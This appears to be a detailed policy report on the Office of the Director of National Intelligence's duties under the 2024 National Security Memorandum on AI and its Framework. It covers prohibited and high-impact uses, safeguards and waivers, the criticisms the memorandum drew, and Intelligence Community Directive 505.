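# ODNI and the 2024 National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence

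## The October 2024 memorandum and the work it gave ODNI

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies of the United States. Congress created it in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, to take over this coordination from the head of the CIA, who had been doing it while also running the CIA. Its head, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), advises the president, sets priorities for the agencies and draws up their main budget. Avril Haines held the post in 2024, and Jay Clayton holds it in late 2026. Clayton is also temporarily leading the White House cyber office, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026). The agencies make up the Intelligence Community (IC), which has 18 members, or "elements": ODNI, the CIA, nine organisations inside the Defense Department, among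 them the National Security Agency (NSA), and seven in other departments. ODNI commands few of them directly and works mostly through directives, budgets and shared standards.

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the first on artificial intelligence. A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to departments and agencies on defence, intelligence or foreign policy. It binds only the executive branch. NSM-25's closing provisions gave no one a right enforceable in court and made the work depend on money appropriated by Congress. A later president can withdraw such an order without Congress. President Trump did so on 5 June 2026, when a new memorandum replaced NSM-25, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

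### The gap in the rules

Federal law separates national security systems from ordinary government computing. National security systems are information systems that hold classified information, or that agencies build into weapons or use for intelligence, codebreaking, secure communications or commanding military forces (44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6)). Payroll, finance and personnel software does not qualify merely because a military or intelligence mission depends on it. The NSA's director is the "National Manager" for the security of national security systems, a role that Trump set out again in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

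In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its Memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer, publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses and apply minimum safeguards wherever AI could affect people's rights or safety. Section 2(c) excluded AI that forms part of a national security system, and the inventory requirement did not apply to the Defense Department or the intelligence community.

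Some members of the public had urged OMB to narrow these exemptions. OMB (2024) declined, arguing that the law limits which systems can count as national security systems, that strict cybersecurity controls already apply to them, and that Congress had kept the IC outside the AI statute on which M-24-10 partly rested. Cybersecurity controls help prevent intrusions and leaks, but they do little to stop a model from wrongly flagging a person as a threat. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, objected that the exemptions left out agencies that were racing to build AI into some of the government's most profound decisions.

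The IC already had its own standards, having released six ethical principles for AI in July 2020 (Breaking Defense, 2020). ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* commit intelligence personnel to obey the law, be as open as secrecy allows, look for and reduce bias, apply human judgment (especially where constitutional rights are at stake), build secure systems and draw on outside science. A longer ethics framework helps staff apply them. But the IC describes the principles as "general norms" that change no existing law or policy. They don't list forbidden uses or require any procedure before a risky one.

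Biden ordered the memorandum in Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, his broad AI order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The section gave two senior White House aides 270 days to run an interagency process and send him a proposal covering AI in national security systems and in military and intelligence work. The memorandum had to guide agencies in adopting AI, with specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. It also had to direct action against adversaries' use of AI. The proposal was due on 26 July 2024, and Biden signed the final version about three months later.

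*Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes NSM-25 and its companion Framework as the defence and intelligence counterpart to M-24-10. The Framework banned some uses of AI and required safeguards for others. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, also left out national security systems. A footnote referred agencies to existing guidelines such as ODNI's 2020 principles but did not mention NSM-25, which was then still in force.

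### Objectives and deadlines

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three objectives. The United States was to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards; and to keep building a stable international framework for governing the technology. ODNI's work fell mainly under the first two. The memorandum (NSM-25) also has a classified annex, which covers adversaries' use of AI, among other things. Agencies had to report to the president on tasks in the annex, so ODNI may have had duties that no public document lists.

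The table gives ODNI's main dated tasks, with each deadline counted from 24 October 2024.

| Task | Section | Due | ODNI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a working group on buying AI | 4.1(e)(i) | 23 November 2024 (30 days) | Joint lead with the Defense Department |
| Form the AI National Security Coordination Group | 6(b)(ii) | 8 December 2024 (45 days) | Co-chair with the Defense Department |
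| Review intelligence priorities for threats to US AI | 3.2(b)(i) | 22 January 2025 (90 days) | Joint lead with National Security Council staff |
| Evaluate shared AI development with allies | 4.1(i)(i) | 23 March 2025 (150 days) | Contributor; the Defense Department leads |
| Identify critical nodes in the AI supply chain | 3.2(b)(ii) | 22 April 2025 (180 days), then ongoing | Lead |
| Issue AI guidance for national security systems | 4.2(g)(i) | 22 April 2025 (180 days), then yearly review | Lead for the 18 IC elements |
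| Recommend changes to purchasing rules | 4.1(e)(ii) | 22 May 2025 (210 days) | Joint lead with the Defense Department |
| Report to the president | 6(b)(i) | 21 July 2025 (270 days), then yearly | Lead for the IC |
| Report on making agencies' AI systems work together | 6(b)(iv) | 24 October 2025 (365 days), then yearly | Co-chair of the group that reports |

Only the first two deadlines fell within Biden's term, and both concerned the founding of a committee. The review of threats was due two days after Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and the supply chain list three months after that. Biden had signed the memorandum twelve days before the presidential election. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri observed that every deadline after 20 January would depend on whether the next administration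 took up the work. By the time the law firm Covington published *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in November, the election had made the memorandum's future uncertain. The change of president did not cancel the memorandum, however, and its tasks remained orders until Trump withdrew them.

### Foreign threats to American AI

The first of ODNI's two tasks on foreign threats, under section 3.2(b)(i), was to review the President's Intelligence Priorities and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. Each administration sets the priorities, and ODNI turns them into the framework, a ranked list of topics that agencies use in deciding where to put their collectors and analysts. ODNI shared the task with the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. After the review, they had to recommend changes that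 would help the agencies spot and assess foreign intelligence threats to the American AI sector and to closely related industries such as chip design and manufacture.

The White House was concerned that foreign states would steal or quietly acquire American work. The memorandum lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods they had used before. Sam Howell of CNAS argued that US export controls on advanced chips had given China a further motive to steal what it could no longer buy. Howell pointed to a marked rise in lawsuits by American companies over stolen intellectual property. Howell also cited chip companies' reports of unprecedented attempts at theft, but acknowledged that these reports were anecdotal.

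It is unclear how far the priorities moved. On the day of signing, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) announced that NSM-25 made collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority", but the public text only orders a review and recommendations. The classified annex may have raised the priority directly, or officials may have already known what the review would recommend.

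### Critical nodes in the supply chain

ODNI's second threat task was larger, and ODNI led it. Section 3.2(b)(ii) gave it 180 days to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. It had to coordinate with the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and with other IC elements. All of them then had a continuing duty to reduce the risks.

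The White House did not define a critical node. The phrase ordinarily means a point that much of a supply chain depends on and that cannot be replaced quickly. An attacker can "disrupt" a factory by stopping its output, or "compromise" it by making its products untrustworthy while it keeps running. Michael Depp of CNAS thought these risks to the chip supply chain received comparatively little attention because so much of the chain runs through allied countries. He cited recent Israeli supply chain attacks and fears that bad weather would halt production. The task as worded covers only foreign actors, so it excludes bad weather.

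The packaging of AI chips could plausibly count as a critical node, though this example is the report's own and nothing public indicates whether ODNI's list includes it. The White House names packaging elsewhere in the memorandum, in section 3.1(c)(iii), as a possible subject for a separate economic study. In packaging, a manufacturer joins a finished processor to stacks of fast memory on a single base. In 2024 one company, TSMC, did most of this work for the leading AI chips, largely in Taiwan, and a new plant takes years to build. If packaging stopped, finished processors would pile up unused.

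The analysts would next ask how a foreign state could disrupt or compromise it. China could disrupt it by blockading Taiwan or restricting exports of a material that the process needs, and hackers could do so by shutting down the software that runs the production line. A bribed employee could compromise it by altering test records so that tampered parts passed inspection. That would be harder to notice and perhaps worse, since the parts would go on to data centres. The task called for the "most plausible" avenues, so the analysts would then have to weigh each one by a state's capability and likely intentions, which is ordinary intelligence work.

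ODNI led the work of identifying the risk, but other departments have most of the means to reduce it. Commerce can subsidise factories and control exports, the Defense Department can plan for a blockade, and the FBI and Homeland Security can warn the companies concerned.

### Critical technical artifacts

The White House used the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using" a model's capabilities if anyone but the developer had it. This information is usually specific to one model or a family of models. The main example is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. Training data and code also qualify in some cases. The definition allows for other artifacts, since future kinds of AI may depend on them.

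Weights matter because they cost far less to copy than to make. A developer may spend a fortune on computing to train a frontier model (one near the limit of current capability), but a thief who copies the weights can run it without repeating the training. Discussing export policy, Janet Egan of CNAS argued that an American lead in computing power would count for little if rivals could steal the finished models, and that data centres were unlikely to hold off a capable state without more help from the security agencies. Such a theft doesn't interrupt the developer's work, because the developer keeps its own copy and may not notice the theft for months. A search for bottlenecks in physical supply could therefore easily miss the danger.

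Biden gave the only specific instruction on critical technical artifacts to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Section 3.2(d)(i) required the committee to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign party access to these artifacts or to other proprietary knowledge of how to build powerful AI. ODNI contributed indirectly, through the review of intelligence priorities and the threat analyses that the law already required the DNI to give the committee.

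### Purchasing, research and allies

ODNI also had to help the government buy AI. Section 4.1(e) told ODNI and the Defense Department to set up a working group within 30 days and to send written recommendations within 210 days to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which maintains the government's purchasing rules. The recommendations had to promote objective measures of safety and security, faster purchasing, competitions that companies without experienced contracting teams could realistically win, and AI systems that several agencies could share. The council only had to "consider" proposing amendments, so the recommendations might not lead to any changes. ODNI and the Defense Department also had a standing instruction to talk to technology and defence companies and investors about emerging capabilities.

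Section 3.3(h) directed ODNI and seven other agencies, including the NSA, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department, to give priority to research on AI safety and trustworthiness and on the security and reliability of AI systems. Possible subjects included interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the effects of labelling synthetic images and video. The section set no deadline and provided no money. In section 3.3(i), which was more specific, the White House noted that AI had already extracted information from redacted and anonymised data. It required the IC, the Defense Department and the Energy Department to consider what this meant for declassifying documents and for deciding when data is anonymous enough to release.

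The Justice Department had to write guidance on the constitutional questions that arise when intelligence agencies acquire and use AI. Section 4.1(g)(i)(B) required it to consult ODNI and the Defense Department, but again set no deadline. The White House did not specify the questions, but an obvious one is whether an agency that queries a model trained on Americans' personal data is conducting a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. ODNI would contribute practical knowledge, and the Justice Department would make the legal judgment.

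ODNI had a similarly limited role in the work with allies. The memorandum gave the Defense Department 150 days to evaluate, in coordination with the State Department and ODNI, whether the United States could develop and share AI with selected partners. The evaluation had to include possible countries, existing agreements to build on, and ways to test joint systems at the right classification level.

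### Common rules and reports

The AI National Security Coordination Group brought together the Chief AI Officers of eleven bodies, including the State, Justice and Energy departments, the CIA and the NSA, with those of ODNI and the Defense Department as co-chairs. According to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI’s John Beieler Assumes Chief AI Officer Role*, Beieler confirmed in April 2024 that he had become ODNI's Chief AI Officer and was already leading a council with members from all 18 IC elements. The new group extended this kind of coordination beyond the IC. It had to look for ways to align agencies' policies on developing, approving, buying, using and evaluating AI, and within 90 days it had to set up a committee on recruiting AI specialists. It could recommend common rules but not impose them.

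Department heads had to issue the binding rules. Section 4.2(g)(i) gave each of them 180 days to issue or update guidance on AI in national security systems, consistent with the Framework. They had to show the guidance to the president's national security adviser before issuing it, review it every year, and publish as much of it as they could, with a classified annex if necessary. ODNI acted for all 18 IC elements and signed Intelligence Community Directive 505, on AI, on 17 January 2025.

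Nine IC elements belong to the Defense Department, which also had to issue AI guidance, so an official at the NSA could be subject to two sets of AI rules. The White House anticipated this problem and told department heads to seek consistency, and the national security adviser to call a meeting at least once a year for that purpose. The NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency each had to send an account of their activities to both ODNI and the Defense Department, which each had to attach it in full to their own reports.

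ODNI's report to the president was due after 270 days and then every year for at least five years. It had to describe in detail what the IC had done on each task, including those in the classified annex, and set out a plan for what came next. NSM-25 does not require ODNI to send the report to Congress or publish any of it, a weakness that critics noticed early. Parrish and colleagues record the ACLU's complaint that secrecy around reporting would make it hard to know which AI tools the agencies were using, and that the agencies were "left to police themselves".

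### Who tested the companies' models

The AI Safety Institute, not ODNI, was the government's main contact with AI companies over the safety of their models. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards body in the Commerce Department. Under section 3.3(c), it arranged voluntary tests of frontier models before and after release, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their own. It had 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two such models before their release. The memorandum assigned classified testing for cyber threats to the NSA and for nuclear threats to the Energy Department. Any agency that tested AI systems had to share its results with the institute within 30 days of finishing. Axios reported that the institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,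 was still testing models for safety in June 2026.

Under section 3.3(d), the institute's role did not include judging whether an AI system was fit for the government's own national security work. An intelligence agency that wanted to use a commercial model had to make that judgment itself, under the rules of the Framework.

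## Which uses of AI the companion framework banned or restricted

The White House released its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the Framework) on the same day as NSM-25. The Framework banned nine uses of AI, allowed a larger group of "high-impact" uses only with set safeguards, and added protections for government staff. Agencies could use AI for other lawful purposes, such as translating foreign newspapers, without these safeguards, although the White House encouraged them to apply them more widely. The June 2026 memorandum has no comparable framework, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group.

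### Scope

The Framework covered new and existing AI that an agency used as a component of a national security system. It applied to the function that relied on AI rather than the whole system. If an agency added face matching to an old database, the rules covered the face matching. Other federal AI stayed under M-24-10. The rules bound the IC and, as Covington explains, any other agency that used AI in a national security system, except the Executive Office of the President (the president's own staff), the Government Accountability Office and the Federal Election Commission.

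A footnote exempted six activities from the Framework's rules. One was basic or applied research, unless the agency was developing a particular application for its own use. Two others were evaluating a product solely to decide whether to buy it and running the controlled tests that the Framework required. The remaining three were regulating other people's use of AI, examining a company's AI when the company was the target of an enforcement or national security action, and developing general standards for measuring AI. So an agency could try out a vendor's tool without an impact assessment, but it needed one once analysts began using the tool in their work.

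### The nine prohibited uses

Agencies could not use AI in any way that broke domestic or international law. The Framework also prohibited them from using it "with the intent or purpose" to do any of the following:

1. Profile, target or track people solely because they exercise their legal rights, such as free speech.
2. Unlawfully restrict free speech or access to a lawyer.
3. Unlawfully disadvantage someone because of race, sex, religion, disability or another listed trait.
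4. Detect or infer a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, such as looking after the health of staff who have consented.
5. Work out a person's religion, race, sexual orientation, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone, such as an image of the face.
6. Estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike, unless the agency has rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversee the estimates.
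7. Make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum, or on entry to the United States.
8. Produce and circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers of this.
9. Remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Department heads could add bans for their own agencies. They had to keep public lists of any additions, with classified annexes where necessary.

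The phrase "with the intent or purpose" made each ban depend on what an agency was trying to do. A watchlist tool that wrongly flagged members of one religion far more often than everyone else would breach the ban on discrimination only if someone intended that result. Otherwise, the agency would have to catch the problem through the bias check for high-impact uses.

The word "solely" left agencies more room. In expert reactions published by Just Security in October 2024, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, observed that agencies can typically cite a reason besides speech for targeting someone. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU made the same objection, citing the past intelligence activities of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). For example, an agency could not track someone only for attending protests, but it might track a protester who had also phoned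 a relative in a hostile country. Likewise, the ban on inferring a person's religion from their face alone did not cover inferring it from their face, name and travel records together.

The framework banned using AI to "unlawfully" suppress speech or discriminate, so these bans covered only conduct that other laws already forbade. In *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja 2024), the law professor Aram Gavoor called some of the safeguards "tautological" because they told agencies to comply with the Constitution and civil rights laws. He added that those laws definitely apply to domestic uses, whereas the United States has historically operated under far fewer constraints abroad. These bans therefore gave less protection to foreigners overseas than to people in the United States.

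The nuclear ban reaffirmed a longstanding American policy, according to Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024). The bans on emotion detection, biometric inference, untested casualty estimates, automated immigration rulings and unlabelled AI reports appear to have added more to existing policy, since Congress has passed no general AI statute that would settle these questions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, told Just Security that he was encouraged to see emotion detection on the list, but noted the caveat about "lawful and justified" reasons. The White House gave only one example of such a reason and left agencies to judge the rest.

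### High-impact uses

A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis for a decision or action" that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. The White House also presumed a use to be high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of any of these activities:

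- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or police action;
- labelling someone a suspected terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where the label could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or rights;
- deciding a person's immigration classification or entry to the country;
- anything on M-24-10's own list of risky uses, such as facial recognition or social media monitoring, if it happened in the United States, affected "US persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) or concerned immigration;
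- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that might unintentionally lend themselves to weapons;
- operating malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, where the software might behave unpredictably, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure;
- producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis with AI as the sole means.

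The presumption was easier to meet than the general definition. For example, a risk score might significantly influence an officer's decision even if the officer relied mainly on an interview. Uses not on the list could also qualify. Facial recognition of a foreigner abroad, for instance, might fall outside the M-24-10 item but meet the general definition.

Some activities appeared on both lists because the rules depended on how an agency used the AI. The framework banned AI from making the final ruling on an asylum claim but allowed it, as a high-impact use, to score the claim for the officer who decided. An agency could circulate an intelligence report written entirely by AI only with a sufficient warning, and it also had to apply the high-impact safeguards. Agencies that followed those safeguards could use a face alone to identify someone in a crowd, but not to infer the person's religion.

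The framework had a separate category for AI whose output was a "significant basis" for decisions with a legal, material or similar effect on service members, civilian federal employees or people with a federal job offer. These included decisions on hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal, performance ratings and medical diagnoses. In addition to following the safeguards for high-impact AI, agencies had to consult the workforce, seek consent where appropriate, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and offer a human appeal where practicable.

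The Framework left autonomous weapons to Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department had revised extensively in 2023. Breaking Defense noted that the directive restricts such weapons but doesn't prohibit them. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), a reporter asked whether the administration would consider banning lethal autonomous weapons, and officials pointed to the directive, the Framework and a 2023 political declaration on military AI without committing to a ban. According to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the June 2026 memorandum ordered the directive updated. A tool that only suggests targets to a commander would probably have counted as high-impact under the Framework's general definition, since lives could depend on its output.

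### A worked example: flagging suspected terrorists

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a tool that combines travel, phone and bank records and scores people for possible links to terrorism. Analysts would review the highest scores and decide whom to propose for a watchlist. The steps below come from the White House's list of minimum risk management practices, which agencies had until 22 April 2025 to begin following for both new and existing tools.

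The agency would first decide which category the tool falls into. If the agency intended the tool to flag people solely for their political speech or religious worship, it could not use it. Otherwise the tool would count as high-impact, because it helps label people as suspected terrorists and that label could keep them out of the country.

The agency would then write a risk and impact assessment. It would have to state the tool's purpose, support the expected benefit with figures or reasoning, and show that AI suited the task better than alternatives such as hiring more analysts. It would also have to consider how the tool could fail. False alarms are a danger because terrorists are rare. Suppose the tool screens ten million people, 100 of whom are real threats, and it catches 99 percent of the threats but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 real threats and about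 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the tool.

In the same assessment, the agency had to check where the data came from, whether the source was reliable, and whether the data covered the range of cases the tool would handle. If the company that built the tool would not share its training data, the agency would need an adequate description of the data instead. Old watchlists would be risky training data because a model could learn past analysts' mistakes as facts.

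Next, the agency would test the tool in a realistic setting. It might run the tool on past cases, compare the flags with what investigators later established, and then try it in one office before releasing it more widely. Where practicable, a reviewer not directly involved in developing the tool would evaluate it separately and give the results to the agency's AI Governance Board. The reviewer could work for the same agency and could be its Chief AI Officer.

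The bias check would compare the tool's accuracy across demographic groups. For example, a tool that matches names might do worse on Arabic names because they can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. The agency would have to find and reduce such problems.

Analysts would need training on the tool's limits and likely errors, and on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The agency would also have to hold specific people accountable for decisions based on the scores, send the riskiest decisions to senior leaders for approval, and give staff a protected way to report misuse. Once the tool was running, the agency would regularly test its performance, periodically review whether it was still needed, and address new risks.

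A wrongly flagged traveller would not learn from any of these steps that AI had played a part, because the rule on notice covered only federal personnel. If the agency used a similar tool to look for insider threats and denied an employee access to classified information as a result, it would have to tell the employee about the AI, as far as other law and policy allowed.

### Waivers and the officials who granted them

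Agencies had 60 days, until 23 December 2024, to appoint a Chief AI Officer and set up an AI Governance Board if they did not already have them. The officer, or someone the officer chose, chaired the board. Its members came from the agency's legal, privacy, cybersecurity, budget and other senior staff. The White House told Chief AI Officers to promote AI and remove barriers to its use while enforcing the limits on it. They also had to track their agency's yearly inventory of high-impact uses, which went to the president's national security adviser.

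Chief AI Officers could also waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific application. In the terrorism example, suppose the agency learns of a possible attack before it has finished checking the tool for bias. After consulting the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, the Chief AI Officer could waive the bias check. The officer would need to assess the risks of this particular tool and conclude in writing that completing the check would have one of these effects:

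- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create an unacceptable obstacle to critical agency operations;
- cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

In this case, the officer would probably cite the obstacle to operations as the reason for skipping the bias check. The tool could then go into use with the other safeguards still in place.

The waiver could last up to a year, and the officer could renew it any number of times. The officer had to inform the agency's leadership at once, and the department head and the national security adviser within three days. A significant change in how the agency used the tool would require a new review of the waiver. Each year the DNI had to publish the total number of waivers in the IC and the number still active. The waiver would add one to that total, but the published count would not have to include the agency that granted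 it or the safeguard it dropped.

Waivers applied only to the minimum practices, so a Chief AI Officer could not use one to lift a ban. For example, the framework banned using AI to estimate casualties without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people, so no officer could waive those two requirements.

### Criticisms and replies

Officials defended the rules partly as a way to speed up the adoption of AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that early safety standards had let trains run faster. An official on the White House press call similarly argued that agencies experiment less when they don't know what the law and policy allow. SecurityWeek's *New Rules for US National Security Agencies Balance AI’s Promise* reported that several AI industry figures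 praised the policy as essential to keeping America's competitive edge. The argument about uncertainty works best for the clear bans, such as the one on automated immigration rulings. A word like "solely" still leaves officials unsure what is allowed, and faster adoption does not in itself protect the people whom agencies watch.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, shared the ACLU's objection that agencies would police themselves, according to Miller's *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (2024). EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) likewise found no clear requirement for independent oversight. In the terrorism example, the same agency would classify, test and review the tool, and decide on any waiver. Patel told Just Security that internal offices at DHS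 had consistently failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists, because they had weak powers and little support from leaders.

Officials on the White House call replied that agencies already had to accredit national security systems, that a group of government lawyers was working on compliance and new legal questions, and that the White House would keep updating the Framework. These checks were all inside the executive branch, but the Framework also required civil liberties and privacy officers to describe every waiver, with its justification, in the reports they already made under a 2007 law. Those reports go to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Patel welcomed the requirement but warned that such reports had often been "sanitized".

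The waivers also drew criticism. In Just Security, Ashley Deeks, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, proposed a high bar for granting them and joint review of high-impact uses by several agencies. Brianna Rosen, a former council official, wanted an external oversight board. Only the Chief AI Officer could grant a waiver, and it had to be in writing and for a specific application. But the agency judged which operations were critical, and the national security adviser received notice only after the decision.

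Other experts worried less about loopholes. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in the same collection that China would not respect American limits and said the categories should not rule out useful tools. Michael Horowitz, who had recently worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum balanced clear limits with rapid adoption and built on decades of experience developing AI safely.

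Civil society groups were worried about secrecy before the Framework existed, and complained in a July 2024 letter to the White House that little was known about the AI already in use (Brennan Center, 2024). Patel later pointed out that the public could not even tell which programmes fell under the Framework and which under M-24-10. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, feared that government secrecy would make AI models even harder to understand, and called the combination a "Frankenstein's Monster". EFF was still raising concerns about transparency in June 2026 (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*).

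The White House required agencies to publish their oversight reports as far as classification allowed, along with waiver counts and any categories they added. But unlike M-24-10, the Framework did not require them to publish their inventories.

Like NSM-25, the Framework created no right enforceable in court, though it left existing constitutional and statutory rights intact. The White House listed procedures for receiving, investigating and redressing complaints among the tasks agencies should consider for their oversight officials. Toomey objected that NSM-25 did not provide for individual notice or redress, unlike OMB's rules for other federal AI. A traveller who never learned about the tool would have little reason to complain or sue over it.

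## How ODNI put the memorandum into practice, November 2024 to May 2026

ODNI's first public step was to release legal guidance on foundation models, which are general-purpose AI systems trained on broad data, such as those behind chatbots. Lawyers from several agencies had written the guidance shortly before Biden signed NSM-25, which they called "forthcoming". ODNI disclosed the guidance in November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*.

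### The interim guidance on foundation models

The existing privacy rules were much older than the technology. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence gathering, was signed by President Reagan in 1981. Under it, each agency follows guidelines, approved by the Attorney General, on when it may collect, search, keep and share information about US persons. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman 2026) describes a mismatch between these rules, designed for databases, and AI models. An official can find and delete a record in a database, but training data leaves its traces as patterns spread across a model's weights. Feldman credits ODNI with the first attempt to apply the old rules to foundation models.

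Many commercial models have learned from text that includes Americans' personal data. If buying such a model counted as collecting that data, an agency would need legal grounds to hold information on huge numbers of people of no intelligence interest. The lawyers decided that it generally doesn't count. In the full text, which an archive of AI policies reproduces as AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), they wrote that acquiring a model "does not, by itself, generally constitute 'collection'" of its training data. They allowed for exceptions, depending mainly on two things:

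- whether the agency can get at the training data in its original form, either directly or by reverse-engineering the model or de-anonymising the data;
- whether it has the authorisation and the intent to do so.

An agency that could extract personal records from a model, but had no plan to, would therefore probably not have collected them. This makes models easier to acquire and leaves much of the privacy protection to the rules on use. Before acquiring a model, agencies still had to examine its purpose and, as far as practicable, its training data. They could acquire it only if its value outweighed the risks they could not reduce.

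An analyst might ask a model about a named American and get a home address that is not in the agency's files. If the analyst saves or uses the address, the agency is presumed to have collected it, and the Attorney General's limits on keeping and sharing it apply. The presumption does not arise if the analyst only reads the answer. If the agency had already held the address, the answer would not normally be a new collection, though any existing limits on the address would remain. The same tests apply when the analyst uses a public chatbot. They depend on what the analyst reasonably understands the agency to hold, which may be hard to know in a large agency.

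The lawyers also said that when an agency trains a model further on its own intelligence, or connects the model to a database, the legal limits on that intelligence still apply. For example, if an agency trains a model on data it collected under Executive Order 12333, the order's rules on searching that data also cover prompts to the model. Agencies were to consult the Justice Department and ODNI before using anything obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law on spying inside the United States. The lawyers promised to review the guidance every six months.

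On 2 December 2024 ODNI issued a standard on how intelligence reports should cite public data, commercial data and open-source intelligence. It covers material from generative AI and from models that sort or label data, according to Federal News Network. It replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. The new standard gave analysts a common way to show readers where AI had contributed, which was more important because the Framework banned unlabelled AI reports.

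### Intelligence Community Directive 505

ODNI's main response to NSM-25 was Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505), which it had begun drafting before the memorandum was issued. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Beieler, ODNI's Chief AI Officer, said in May 2024 that the rules would start at a "very high level" because officials were "still figuring a lot of this stuff out". In August Beieler told the newspaper that many of the provisions were good practice whoever governed the country. Haines signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president and about three months before NSM-25's deadline for such guidance.

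The original text of ODNI's directive, *Artificial Intelligence*, requires the DNI to appoint a Chief AI Officer for the whole IC. This officer is responsible for carrying out the directive and chairs a council of the agencies' Chief AI Officers. Each agency had 30 days to name its own officer. Beieler already led such a council, so the directive mostly formalized it. The council can advise and share good practice, but the IC's Chief AI Officer issues the guidance, which agencies must follow on some subjects, such as training models on Americans' data.

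The IC's Chief AI Officer must designate a central registry of AI models, but ODNI set no deadline for creating it. Agencies must then document and register each of their models so that an analyst at one agency can find what another has built or bought. Models too sensitive for general discovery may go in separate registries. The registry differs from the Framework's inventory of high-impact uses because one model may have dozens of uses.

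Section D.5.b requires the IC's Chief AI Officer to write a risk management framework for all 18 agencies. It must include the prohibitions and safeguards in NSM-25 and the Framework, and the officer may add to them. An agency that waives a safeguard must normally report the waiver, and any renewal, to the Chief AI Officer within three days. The Chief AI Officer then makes the waiver available to ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer. Neither officer has express power to overturn it. Under the Framework alone, agencies reported waivers to their own leaders and the national security adviser, so ODNI added a second way for someone outside the agency to learn of a waiver quickly.

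The directive requires agencies to build or buy AI that they can audit for performance and compliance, and to audit it periodically. Agencies conduct these audits themselves, and the directive requires only that their own staff be able to review and verify the results. This does little to answer critics who objected that agencies would police themselves. ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer must also report to the DNI on AI oversight at least once a year, but the directive does not require the report to be published.

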